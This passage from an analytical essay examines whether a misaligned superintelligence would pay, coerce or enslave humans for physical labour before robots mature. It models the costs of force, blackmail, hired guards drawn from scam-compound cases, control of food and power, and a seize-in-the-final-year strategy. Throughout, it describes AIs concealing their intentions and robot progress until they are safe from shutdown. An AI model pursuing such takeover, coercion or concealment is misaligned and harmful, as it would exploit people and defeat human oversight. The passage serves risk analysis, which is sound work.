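Surveillance could therefore make force profitable within a gap of ordinary length, at least for work where cameras can show whether someone is trying. The figure for deception is the most worrying, because a system that tricked people into a remote camp and then took their passports might recover its costs in six months. But in work that requires care, a captive who did a third as much useful work as a paid employee would never be worth holding, even if capturing her cost nothing.

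Cost per unit is a good guide when the system can get as many workers as it likes. If workers are scarce, it also has to consider the output it loses when each worker does less. Domar's rule for this case is that an owner gains by replacing slaves with free workers only if a free worker's extra output exceeds the difference between a free worker's wage and a slave's upkeep.

Suppose a paid worker under AI direction produces $60 an hour and earns $30, leaving the system $30. A captive who works half as hard produces $30 and costs $10, leaving $20 before the cost of capture. If the work is worth $120 an hour, the system keeps $90 from the paid worker and $50 from the captive. If it is worth only $35, the system keeps $5 from the paid worker and $7.50 from the captive, again before the cost of capture. So when force lowers effort, more valuable work tends to favour pay, provided that wages do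 not rise as fast as the value of the work. If rival employers bid the wage up to $55 for work worth $60, a paid worker would leave the system just $5, and force would look attractive again, as it did to the Russian soldiers.

### When force would win

Some people would refuse to work for a misaligned system at any wage, particularly if they knew what it planned to do. Governments often use conscription when too few people volunteer for a war. But a government may need most of the young men in the country, while a system could often make do with people who were willing or who didn't know who was employing them. Refusal would matter most if the system depended on a few specialists, such as the technicians who can repair one type of chip-making machine, and none of them would cooperate. Their work requires great care, so even if the system kidnapped them and forced them to work, the machines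 might end up broken.

A system might also be unable to pay. Banks could freeze its accounts, or sellers could refuse its money. It might then offer medical advice or software in exchange for labour, but it could not make such offers widely while hiding from the authorities. The soldiers Domar describes turned to serf labour partly because they were short of money, and a superintelligence cut off from the economy could have the same motive. But guards and fences also cost money, so a system too poor to hire people would often be too poor to capture them. The exception would be a system that had little to spend but already controlled weapons or loyal followers.

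The need for labour might also last long enough to recover the cost of capture, most likely if robot hardware stayed unreliable for ten years or more, or if governments kept the system from building robots. But the system would have to decide early, when it needed workers most and could not yet know how quickly robots would improve. If they improved in two years, it would have spent $50,000 on each captive and recovered less than half of it, whereas a system that had hired people could stop hiring.

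## Could a system that is poor at physical work capture and hold people?

The worked example put the cost of each capture at $50,000, which assumes somebody is available to do it. Seizing and keeping people is physical work. A captor has to find a person who doesn't want to be found, move him, house him, bring him food, unblock the drains and notice if he escapes. Most of this would be hard for a robot because it takes place in buildings designed for human bodies, conditions change from day to day, and a prisoner can fight back, unlike the objects in Apple's tabletop test.

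The main objection to the idea that machines would enslave people is therefore that a system able to capture and hold workers would have much less need of them. A system can't seize and guard anyone without capable machines, and machines that can chase, restrain and feed unwilling adults could also dig trenches and replace valves.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines a similar choice for an AI that runs on stolen computing power and is trying to act in the physical world. It would have to use robots or get people to work for it, and in his scenario it pays them.

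A commenter in the LessWrong thread on whether AIs would need people thought the slavery scenario was nearly contradictory, because it assumes machines that are efficient enough to subjugate humanity but cannot turn energy into work more efficiently by building robots than by feeding people. The reply was the argument about the stopover on the way to Jupiter, that people largely sustain themselves and the AI would need them only for a while.

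The reply's point about timing is good, because subjugating people might take mostly planning and a few weapons, while a robot workforce takes factories and years. A system could therefore subjugate people well before it could build the robots. The point that people sustain themselves holds only if they stay fairly free. Prisoners can grow food, cook and mend their roofs only if their captor gives them tools and room to move, and then it needs more guards. So the reply is a better argument for leaving a population where it is and demanding some of its labour than for building Warwick's camps.

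### Power without a body

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to take over, because it could act through people. He says the most damaging people in history gained control of large parts of the world by convincing others with words, not through physical strength. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI with internet access could spread copies of itself, persuade people on a large scale, and gather money and helpers, partly through hacking and blackmail.

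Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that if AIs turned on people, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would do so. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI able to do any remote job could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and recruit human allies, who could rent property and servers in their own names. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we should worry about both.

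Both arguments make it plausible that a system could become powerful without a body, but holding prisoners takes physical work. The dictators Ord presumably has in mind had millions of followers to arrest and guard people. The people Karnofsky imagines on another planet could rob banks and run companies, but they would need a jailer on Earth to keep even one prisoner.

In a post on self-sufficient AI, Cotra suggests that AIs might manipulate or coerce some people into providing the infrastructure they need, perhaps in secret. She also thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If so, both halves of the dilemma would be too simple, because a system could for a time have power over people and still need their physical work. Whether it could use that power to extract labour depends on the means available to it.

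### Threats

Threatening someone takes much less dexterity than doing her job. Breaking a pump is easier than repairing it, and a drone can follow an electrician home even if it can't tighten a screw. Other threats, such as blackmail, don't require a robot. This directly answers the dilemma, because a machine that can frighten an electrician may still be unable to replace her.

The result would be forced labour in the legal sense. The International Labour Organization's convention covers any work that is exacted from a person under threat of a penalty and that the person did not volunteer for. An electrician who works under blackmail meets that definition even if she sleeps at home. However, she still has her house, her friends and a telephone, so she is better off than a slave in a camp.

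The telephone is also the main risk to the system, because workers can use it to report the threats. Suppose, for illustration, that each threatened worker has a 1% chance of alerting the authorities each month. If the system threatens ten people, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will do so in the first month. With 100 people the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. The system could monitor calls and messages, but workers could still tell their neighbours in person. The authorities might not believe the first report, or the system might be paying them, but a large workforce would keep producing more reports.

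Threats therefore work better against a few people in important positions than against thousands of labourers. Karnofsky's examples are political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. A company director acting under threat could order the construction of a data centre, which ordinary paid employees would then build. The system would have used coercion to get physical work done without enslaving the workers.

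### Human guards and the scam compounds

People can also guard the captives. For several years, criminal gangs in South-East Asia have lured foreigners with offers of ordinary jobs, locked them in compounds and forced them to defraud strangers online. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with 19 victims and testimony from dozens of others. It cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries. Some of these workers went willingly, so the figure is not a count of prisoners, but recruiters had deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. OHCHR's 2023 report, *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*, gave estimates of at least 120,000 people in forced scam work in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia.

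The methods are mostly old-fashioned. Victims told OHCHR about armed guards in uniform and high walls topped with barbed wire. Some compounds covered more than 500 acres and had their own supermarkets and restaurants. Captives also help control each other. A Bangladeshi man said he was ordered to beat other workers, and several people said they never knew whom they could trust. CNA's *Raids, stranded victims and new criminal tactics* describes a Ugandan man, Abdul, whose escorts carried machetes and arrows as they dragged him through the jungle.

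Inside, managers take away passports and often phones. They fine people for missing targets, so debts grow faster than pay, and warn them that the police will arrest them for immigration offences if they leave. Most of the victims OHCHR interviewed received some wages, but none received everything the recruiter had promised. Some had to settle a "bill" of several thousand dollars before they could go, and OHCHR cites ransom demands as high as $100,000.

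The gangs also rely on protection from outside. Victims saw police officers visit compounds and take money, and managers often knew about raids in advance. OHCHR quotes the UN's drugs and crime office as saying that large scam centres "could not exist without some official complicity". Walls are much more effective at holding people if the police send back those who escape.

Escaping without help is dangerous. Victims described people who died falling from roofs and balconies, and in September 2025 a Chinese court convicted traffickers of killing ten people who had disobeyed or tried to escape. Some people got out because their families paid or the authorities intervened. About 7,000 left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks in February 2025. Police freed Abdul after a month. AP's *Lured into an online scam network* describes a Ghanaian man who reached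 Cambodia in November 2025 and got out when police raided his compound in January. Cambodia had more than 3,400 suspects in custody by August 2026, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026). But OHCHR warns that scam centres often reopen or move after a raid and replace lost workers.

A superintelligence that could pay gangs like these would not need robots to hold people. According to NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026), their business thrived in Phnom Penh for more than half a decade before the crackdown. A superintelligence would probably not stay poor at physical work for that long.

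The compounds are weaker evidence about physical labour, because the captives work at screens. They can be kept in one building all day, and managers can see exactly how much money each of them brings in. Shuiab, a 24-year-old Ugandan interviewed by NPR, had come for a job as a delivery driver at $850 a month, but his captors made him scam Americans instead. A captive delivery driver would be much harder to hold, because he would have to leave the building to do his job.

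A captor can fence off a mine, a farm or a building site, but much of the work in which people would keep their advantage longest is scattered across ordinary buildings. A captive electrician would need an escort to every job, and if an AI can guide almost anyone through a repair, the escort could do it without the captive.

Violence is also more wasteful when the work is manual, because someone who is injured or starved may still be able to type but can't carry cement up a ladder. The Ghanaian man's captors broke his wrist, and months later he still could not grip with his left hand. Another victim told OHCHR that after 15 to 20 days with hardly any food, his group "could not even stand".

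The system would also have to pay guards. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, so if a camp of 500 captives needed ten posts, it would need 42 guards, or about one for every 12 captives. The system would have to pay cooks, managers and corrupt officials too, and it could discipline all these people only through other people. They could sell the captives, blackmail the system or tell the police where its servers were. If the system could pay guards enough to keep them loyal, it could presumably also hire people to do the physical work.

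The scam bosses could also, in principle, hire people openly, and they can afford to. One estimate in OHCHR's report puts the industry's worldwide profits at $64 billion a year. That is more than $200,000 for each of its 300,000 workers, though both numbers are uncertain. Other forced labour earns far less per victim, and employers tend to pay wages for valuable work rather than force people to do it, so the scam industry's use of forced labour needs explaining.

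Part of the reason is probably secrecy. Many people would not knowingly take a job defrauding pensioners, so recruiters lie to them, and once they have seen the business from inside they could report it. A misaligned system might have the same problem. If it hired honest builders for a project whose purpose would horrify them, it would have a reason to stop them leaving if they found out. This seems to me a more likely route to slavery than a plan to save on wages, and the builders would be slaves in the full sense, with the AI as a distant owner. A careful system could avoid this by giving each crew a harmless-looking part of the job.

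### Money, food and electricity

A system that controlled a region's payments, food supplies or power grid could compel people to work without capturing them. It could pay only those who worked for it, or cut off food or power to a town that refused. It would not need guards, because people would come to work to keep their income and supplies.

Controlling people by cutting off their supplies takes fewer resources than running a camp, but it still depends on other people. Today human workers drive the food lorries, stock the shops and repair the grid, and many of them would refuse to starve their neighbours. Software can shut off a payment account or a power supply more easily than it can stop people sharing food, using cash or wiring up a generator. Thailand has tried something like this against the scam compounds, by disrupting the electricity, internet and fuel that reached them across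 the border. According to OHCHR, the gangs allegedly got back online with Starlink satellite receivers, and investigators found dozens of the receivers in compounds around Myawaddy, Myanmar.

Cutting off supplies is also a blunt way to manage a workforce. Hungry people work badly, and a town without electricity can't make circuit boards. The system's own data centres might depend on the same grid and its technicians. The system would do better to control something that people want badly but can live without for a while, such as their savings.

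How bad this would be for people depends on how the system used its control. If it were only the largest employer in a region, with no large competitors, it could hold wages down and demand long hours, which would be exploitation but not slavery. If it caused the hunger to make people work, that would be forced labour, because people would be working under threat of a penalty. If it also stopped people from leaving the region, the arrangement would resemble Russian serfdom, which needed far fewer guards than a prison but still needed a government to catch peasants who left.

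### Why timing matters

A system would most want human labour before it had many robots, when people could probably still stop it. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to mostly behave themselves during this period. If their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He thinks the AIs would wait until they had servers that people could not switch off and enough allies or weapons to defend them.

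Captives would make such waiting riskier than contented employees would, because each captive is a witness and most have relatives who will start asking where they are. AP reports that Cambodia stepped up its crackdown under international pressure, after the death of a South Korean student in the scam industry and the American indictment of a businessman. Campaigners had been reporting abuses for years, so exposure doesn't always bring a quick response. But governments would presumably move faster against an AI holding prisoners than against gangs that paid the local police.

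Later, the system could use force more safely but would gain less from it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes this change using three milestones. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can produce anything at all without people. They reach "parity" when losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people. They reach "supremacy" when the sector would produce more without people, because people contribute less than it takes to deal with them and feed them. She adds that once AIs reach supremacy in producing chips, power and everything else they run on, taking over the world would be trivial for them. On that account, by the time a system could most easily coerce people, it would have no reason to feed them for their labour.

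The table combines her milestones with Karnofsky's account of how AIs might gain power. The pairing is rough because a system could become safe from shutdown earlier or later than the table shows.

| Stage | Need for human labour | Ability to coerce |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed:** people can still shut the system down, and it has few useful robots | Very high. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people | Low. It can threaten individuals or pay criminals, but each captive might expose it |
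| **Secure but short of robots:** it has protected servers and armed allies, and machines do much of the routine work | High at first, then falling from millions of people to thousands | High wherever its allies control the territory |
| **Self-sufficient:** robots build and repair other robots | Close to zero | Very high |

The system would both badly need human labour and be well able to capture and hold people only at the start of the middle stage, just after it has become safe from shutdown and before robots can do most repairs. It would then have guards or a friendly government to hold people, but would still need them for repairs such as plumbing.

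How long this window lasts depends on how soon robots can replace human workers. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be able to keep growing without any people within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He thinks AI could run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. If he is right, the window could be long. If the physical gap lasted two to five years, the window would probably last a year or two at most, because the system would spend some of the gap making itself secure. A captive would then work perhaps 4,000 hours, well short of the 10,000 at which forced labour became as cheap as paid labour in the main example, though recruiting captives by deception could still be worthwhile.

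The window would close sooner if Lee is right that an AI needing only a thousand human bodies could get by with humanoid robots that broke down every week, as long as it kept repairing or replacing them. Robots could then replace the workforce at about the time it became small enough to guard. The exception would be a few specialists whose skills are hard to write down, such as the people in Taiwan who know which settings keep a particular chip-making machine working. They would be few enough to imprison, but force is a poor way to get such careful work out of people.

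A system would have the best opportunity to capture people and force them to work if it came to power suddenly, with the help of an army or a government, while robots were still scarce. It would then have soldiers to guard the captives and millions of jobs that only people could do.

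## Would a superintelligence that already held power keep people working?

Suppose a superintelligence has captured people on a large scale, and nobody is left who could make it release them. It could keep them working for years, work them until they collapse, or get rid of them and use their land. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives the most explicit account of how such a system would choose. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies economists' models of bandits and kings to a system that gives human welfare no weight.

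In his running example, the system needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He says the same reasoning applies to human labour. He starts with a world where people can still defend themselves, then weakens their position step by step.

At the start, governments can punish theft. The system does best by stealing and getting away with it, less well by trading, and worst by stealing and being punished with fines or cuts to its electricity. People will punish a theft only if that costs them less than putting up with it. If a theft does $10 million of harm and punishing it would cost $4 million, the threat is believable and the system trades. If punishing it would cost $15 million, the system steals. Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some theft for this reason, as societies tolerate some crime. A system might therefore get away with holding a few hundred workers captive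 somewhere remote, if freeing them meant shutting down data centres that a whole economy relied on.

Thompson then supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If one system takes everything, people move to another's territory. A system that cares enough about its future income will therefore take less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

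This protects people only if they can leave and another system wants them. Superintelligences might agree to forbid people from moving, much as Russia did when it created serfdom, and Thompson acknowledges that such collusion would remove the option to leave. He also suggests that a rival might take less because it has little use for zinc. That is less reassuring when applied to labour, because a system with little use for workers would have little reason to let refugees in.

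### The rational slave-owner

Thompson next considers a case with one dominant system and nowhere to go. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared a roving bandit, who takes everything from a village and moves on, with one who stays and taxes it. The bandit who stays has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in the village, because he gets a share of whatever it produces next year.

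In the model, the system can seize everything people have made and get S, or tax them and get a smaller amount, T. Taxing leaves people enough that they have reason to keep producing. After a seizure they produce much less, and the system gets only s in each later period. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period from now is worth today.

Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

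T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The numerator is what the system gives up today by taxing instead of seizing, and the denominator is how far its takings fall after a seizure. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 5 (invented numbers), the threshold is 60/95, or about 0.63. A system with a discount factor of 0.9 would value taxing at 400 and seizing at 145, so it would tax. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would value taxing at 80 and seizing at 105, so it would seize.

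Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. He thinks a patient system might limit how much it takes from people, for instance with a fixed tax schedule, so that they would feel safe enough to produce more. He therefore worries about proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future. Advocates of these proposals hope that such AIs would have less reason to seek power, but Thompson points out that a powerful one would also have less reason to leave people anything.

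He then applies the model to slavery. A slave-owner has a claim to what another person produces without paying the market price for it, so the same reasoning should lead the owner to keep slaves productive. Thompson expects a patient system to provide food, healthcare and education wherever these increase what it can take in the long run. Its self-interest would be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

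The word "gratuitous" is important here. Overseers on cotton plantations whipped people because it raised output, and Thompson's owner would do the same wherever whipping had that effect.

The owner would also spend no more on keeping a worker alive than it would cost to replace her. If a new captive costs $50,000, a $10,000 operation on a mechanic with years of work left is a good investment. If deception brings in new captives for $5,000 each, the owner would save money by letting her die and replacing her. A system that needed ten million workers would use only about one in 350 of the world's existing workers, and would have no encompassing interest in the rest.

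Children would do badly too. If the gap lasted five years, a ten-year-old would be only fifteen at the end of it, so an owner who cared only about labour would gain almost nothing by educating her. The owner might still feed her so that her parents would work harder, or so that it could threaten them by stopping.

### If the work runs out

Thompson's calculations all sum over an infinite future. He assumes that people's output stays valuable, and he defends this in a footnote by appeal to comparative advantage, since a superintelligence would have better uses for its mind than mining zinc. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a worker's output is worth more than the food they need.

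Suppose instead that robots take over after N years and that human output is worthless to the system from then on. Thompson does not calculate this case, so the table extends his model, using the same invented numbers, one-year periods and a discount factor of 0.9. It also includes a plan he leaves out, in which the system taxes people until the final year and then takes everything.

| Years until robots take over (N) | Tax every year | Seize everything at once | Tax, then seize in the final year |
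|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 76 | 104.5 | 130 |
| 3 | 108.4 | 108.6 | 157 |
| 4 | 137.6 | 112.2 | 181.3 |
| 5 | 163.8 | 115.5 | 203.2 |
| 10 | 260.5 | 127.6 | 283.8 |

If a system must either tax throughout or seize at once, seizing is better for it when robots are three years away or less, though only barely at three years. Taxing is better at four years or more. The physical gap will most likely last two to five years, a range that includes both cases, so even a patient system might not behave as Thompson expects.

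The last column is more worrying. By delaying a seizure for a year, the system gives up 60 now and gains 95 a year later, which is worthwhile whenever its discount factor is above 60/95, or about 0.63, the same threshold as before. So if there is a final year, which there isn't in Thompson's version, a system patient enough to pass his test would tax people until that year and then take everything.

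People might see this coming. If they knew in which year the system would seize everything, they would produce very little that year. The system would then do better to do so a year earlier, but people who expected that would stop producing earlier still, and so on until the arrangement collapsed. The system would therefore have a strong reason to hide how well its robots were doing. People would have little reason to trust a promise of fixed taxes, because nobody could enforce it and the system would gain by breaking it at the end.

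These numbers fit zinc better than labour, because nobody can seize a worker's next ten years of work today. The nearest equivalent is to work people so hard that they break down. Suppose this raised the first year's takings to only 60, because the hours in a day are limited. The threshold would drop to 0.36, and steady work would beat exhausting people at the start in any gap of two years or more. An owner would have good reason to keep its workers healthy for most of the gap, but no reason to do so in the final year.

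The system would have more to gain from seizing property, because houses, factories and mines are together worth several years of output. At a discount factor of 0.9, a seizure that brought in 500 would be worth 545 to the system if nothing else changed, compared with 400 for taxing, even if people's output stayed valuable forever. The system's best plan might be to take almost everything people own but keep them fit to work, roughly as slave-owners did.

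Patience also depends on how secure the system is. If it had a 30% chance each year of losing its captives to a revolt or a rival, next year's takings would be worth only 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, of this year's, which is just below the threshold. Backups protect the system's existence but not its hold on people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book, that a new superintelligence would face a deadline it didn't control, because people might soon build another one, and that this could force it to act early.

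### Payment in advance

In Thompson's final case, which is meant to be the bleakest, the system has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many systems have a weak claim to the same zinc. It therefore gains nothing by leaving people able to produce more later. He argues that people could still protect themselves by mining only as much as they need. The system can't steal zinc that is still in the ground, so if it wants more it has to pay first. He adapts this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

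Whether the system pays people depends on what else it could do with its time. Suppose the zinc is worth E on delivery and ignoring people is worth I. The system pays people when its discount factor is at least I/E, which is 0.8 if E is 50 and I is 40. Otherwise it leaves them alone to live at subsistence level.

This would work for people who are free to stop working, but it is hard to apply to captives. They could bargain only by refusing to work, and a slave-owner punishes refusal. One reader of the LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* similarly objects that if people could produce more from some amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to produce it. Refusal would be more effective in repair work, where shirking is hard to detect.

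The bargain also gets weaker as robots improve, because the system then has better alternatives to dealing with people. If I rises from 40 to 48, the discount factor needed to sustain the bargain rises to 0.96. Once I passes 50, no amount of patience can sustain it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the system is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. This leaves out the possibility that people stop being useful. In his model, a system that doesn't want human output ignores people, but being ignored is safe only if they aren't in the way.

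### The land and energy people use

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* that people could survive an indifferent superintelligence only by staying useful to it, and that they couldn't stay useful because it would get more out of their matter and energy by rearranging them into something more efficient. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky compares the situation to the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

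A rough calculation supports him, assuming good robots exist. Farming takes up nearly 50 million square kilometres, or about 0.6 hectares per person. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so the land that feeds one person could supply 60 kilowatts, enough to run 60 robots drawing a kilowatt each. Captives on a diet of rice and beans might need only a quarter of that land, but that quarter could still power 15 robots, which would probably be worth more than one human worker.

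Thompson relies on a long horizon to restrain the system, but a long horizon would give it more reason to replace people if machines could make more from people's land and energy. Suppose the system would get 50 a year from machines using those resources, compared with 40 in taxes from people. Replacing people would gain it 10 a year forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 100, so the system would replace them if doing so cost less than 100. At 0.99, it is worth 1,000. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly argues that if AIs can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to get rid of people and spend their upkeep on more AI labour.

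However, the land is of little use to the system until it has enough machines to build on it. Before then, people would have to install the panels. The land therefore becomes worth taking at about the time the system stops needing human labour. If it cleared people off their farms too early, it would lose its workforce and gain land it had little use for yet.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town thinks a superintelligence could easily get energy and computing equipment without taking them from people, and would probably do better in outer space. He expects that a sufficiently advanced system would need negligible resources to keep people happy. He also calls slavery "likely a sub-optimal way" to extract labour, because robots are cheaper, better and more reliable, and because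 a clever system could get what it wanted through drugs, manipulation or brainwashing.

Van Belle gives no figures for these claims. His claim about robots is plausible after the gap but not during it. Brainwashing is also an odd alternative to slavery, because if a system drugged people so that they no longer wanted to leave, most of us would say it had enslaved them more thoroughly.

His point about resources is better. The Sahara is sunny and mostly empty, so a system that needed a few more power stations would have no reason to begin with farmland. But much would depend on how much the system wanted. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes narrow goals, such as giving advice on one share purchase in the next minute, from broad ones, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on time or method. He thinks systems with narrow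 goals would probably need modest resources and leave people enough to live on. A system with a broad enough goal might take the Sahara first and the farmland later. Bales considers it an open question whether AIs will have broad goals.

Even if feeding people took very few resources, an indifferent system would still need a reason to do it. Van Belle points out that people set aside large areas for conservation, but they do so mostly because some of them care about wildlife. He suggests reasons why a sentient superintelligence might care about people, such as hoping to set an example for its successors. But a system that cared about them would not be indifferent, so this doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares.

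### The danger people pose

A system might also control people to stop them interfering, for example by shutting it down or building a competitor. Bales gives this as the second reason, besides labour, for an AI to want power over people.

For a very ambitious system, this risk could outweigh anything people produced. Suppose it values its whole future at 1,000,000 and a year's taxes at 40. If keeping people around added a 1-in-25,000 chance each year that they destroyed it, the expected loss would be 40 a year, which would cancel out everything they contributed.

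Killing everyone would be risky too, because the system might miss a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. It could probably remove most of the danger from people by taking away their advanced chips and weapons instead. Bales compares this to how governments already restrict dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end people's ability to use nuclear weapons against it or create rivals to it, and these restrictions might be enough to do both.

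Disarming workers would be harder, because many of the last jobs left to people would be repairs, and anyone who can repair a cooling system can also wreck it. *Instrumental Convergence* adds that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which others make few decisions that matter. A mechanic makes such decisions all day, which gives the system a reason to replace her with a robot even if the robot costs somewhat more.

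So the system could both want people's labour and fear them. Bales argues that AI would have reason to take power over people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control them but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their anger. He allows that the zone might not exist, but notes that a system could be strong in the ways that let it seize power and weak in others, as it would be during the physical gap.

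A system inside the zone might or might not use force. Bales says peaceful trade might give a system both things it wants, since people who profit from dealing with it have less reason to attack it. He cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely because each partner becomes easier to do without. He takes this to suggest that trade would do the most to prevent conflict in a world with a single advanced AI, which seems to conflict with Thompson's view that people are safer when several systems compete for them.

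### Cooperation, avoidance and neglect

Some people expect even a misaligned system to ignore humanity, avoid it or cooperate with it, because that is how species usually live together. People ignore plankton, swim away from jellyfish, and look after bees because bees pollinate crops. Proponents of this view argue that more powerful technology makes it easier to exterminate another species but also easier to cooperate with it or avoid it, so a system's power alone doesn't make the worst outcome more likely.

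That last step seems right, but the examples are less comforting than they look. Beekeepers keep bees working, take much of their honey and drive the hives to crops in flower. Chickens are also useful to people, which has made them extremely numerous but hasn't given them good lives. People have also unintentionally driven many species they ignored to extinction by clearing the places where they lived.

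A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that people might one day be able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if they could trade with mosquitoes, because getting rid of a nuisance can be worth more than trading with it. The commenter thinks people hold back mainly out of a certain sympathy for nature, and that a superintelligence would not have such sympathy for us.

Thompson suggests that people could offer an indifferent system something in return for doing less damage, as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. He argues that the more harm people stood to suffer, the harder they would try to find something to offer. But a self-sufficient system would have no use for anything they could make, and it could take anything else they had. People would have to offer something only free people could give, such as a promise not to fight, and they would need to be dangerous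 enough for that promise to be useful to the system.

Bales describes a case in which people have weapons that could survive a first attack and do serious damage in return. Even a selfish system might then leave them the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. But people who had already spent years in captivity would be unlikely to have such weapons.

### When the last jobs go

Packers would probably lose their value years before plumbers did, so they would reach the final year in the table sooner. An owner might stop feeding its packers in the same month that it paid for a plumber's surgery.

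What happened next would depend a good deal on how people had been living. Those who had stayed in their towns and worked for wages or under threat might still have farms, tools and neighbours. They could feed themselves if the system lost interest in them but left them the land. People in camps would have none of these things and would depend on the system for every meal, so it could kill them by stopping food deliveries.

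Bales thinks a superintelligence might leave people alone once they had nothing to offer and posed no threat, particularly if its goals were narrow. He also notes that a system that gets no value from people has one less reason to avoid harming them. Freed captives might still pose a threat, because they would know where the power stations were and have good reason to want revenge. A system that had enslaved people would therefore find it riskier to let them go than one that had paid them.

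A superintelligence might keep some people as insurance. Its robots could share an undiscovered fault that makes them all fail at about the same time, and a cautious system would want people available who could repair them. But Cotra's thousand workers might be enough for that, and the system could choose whom to keep.
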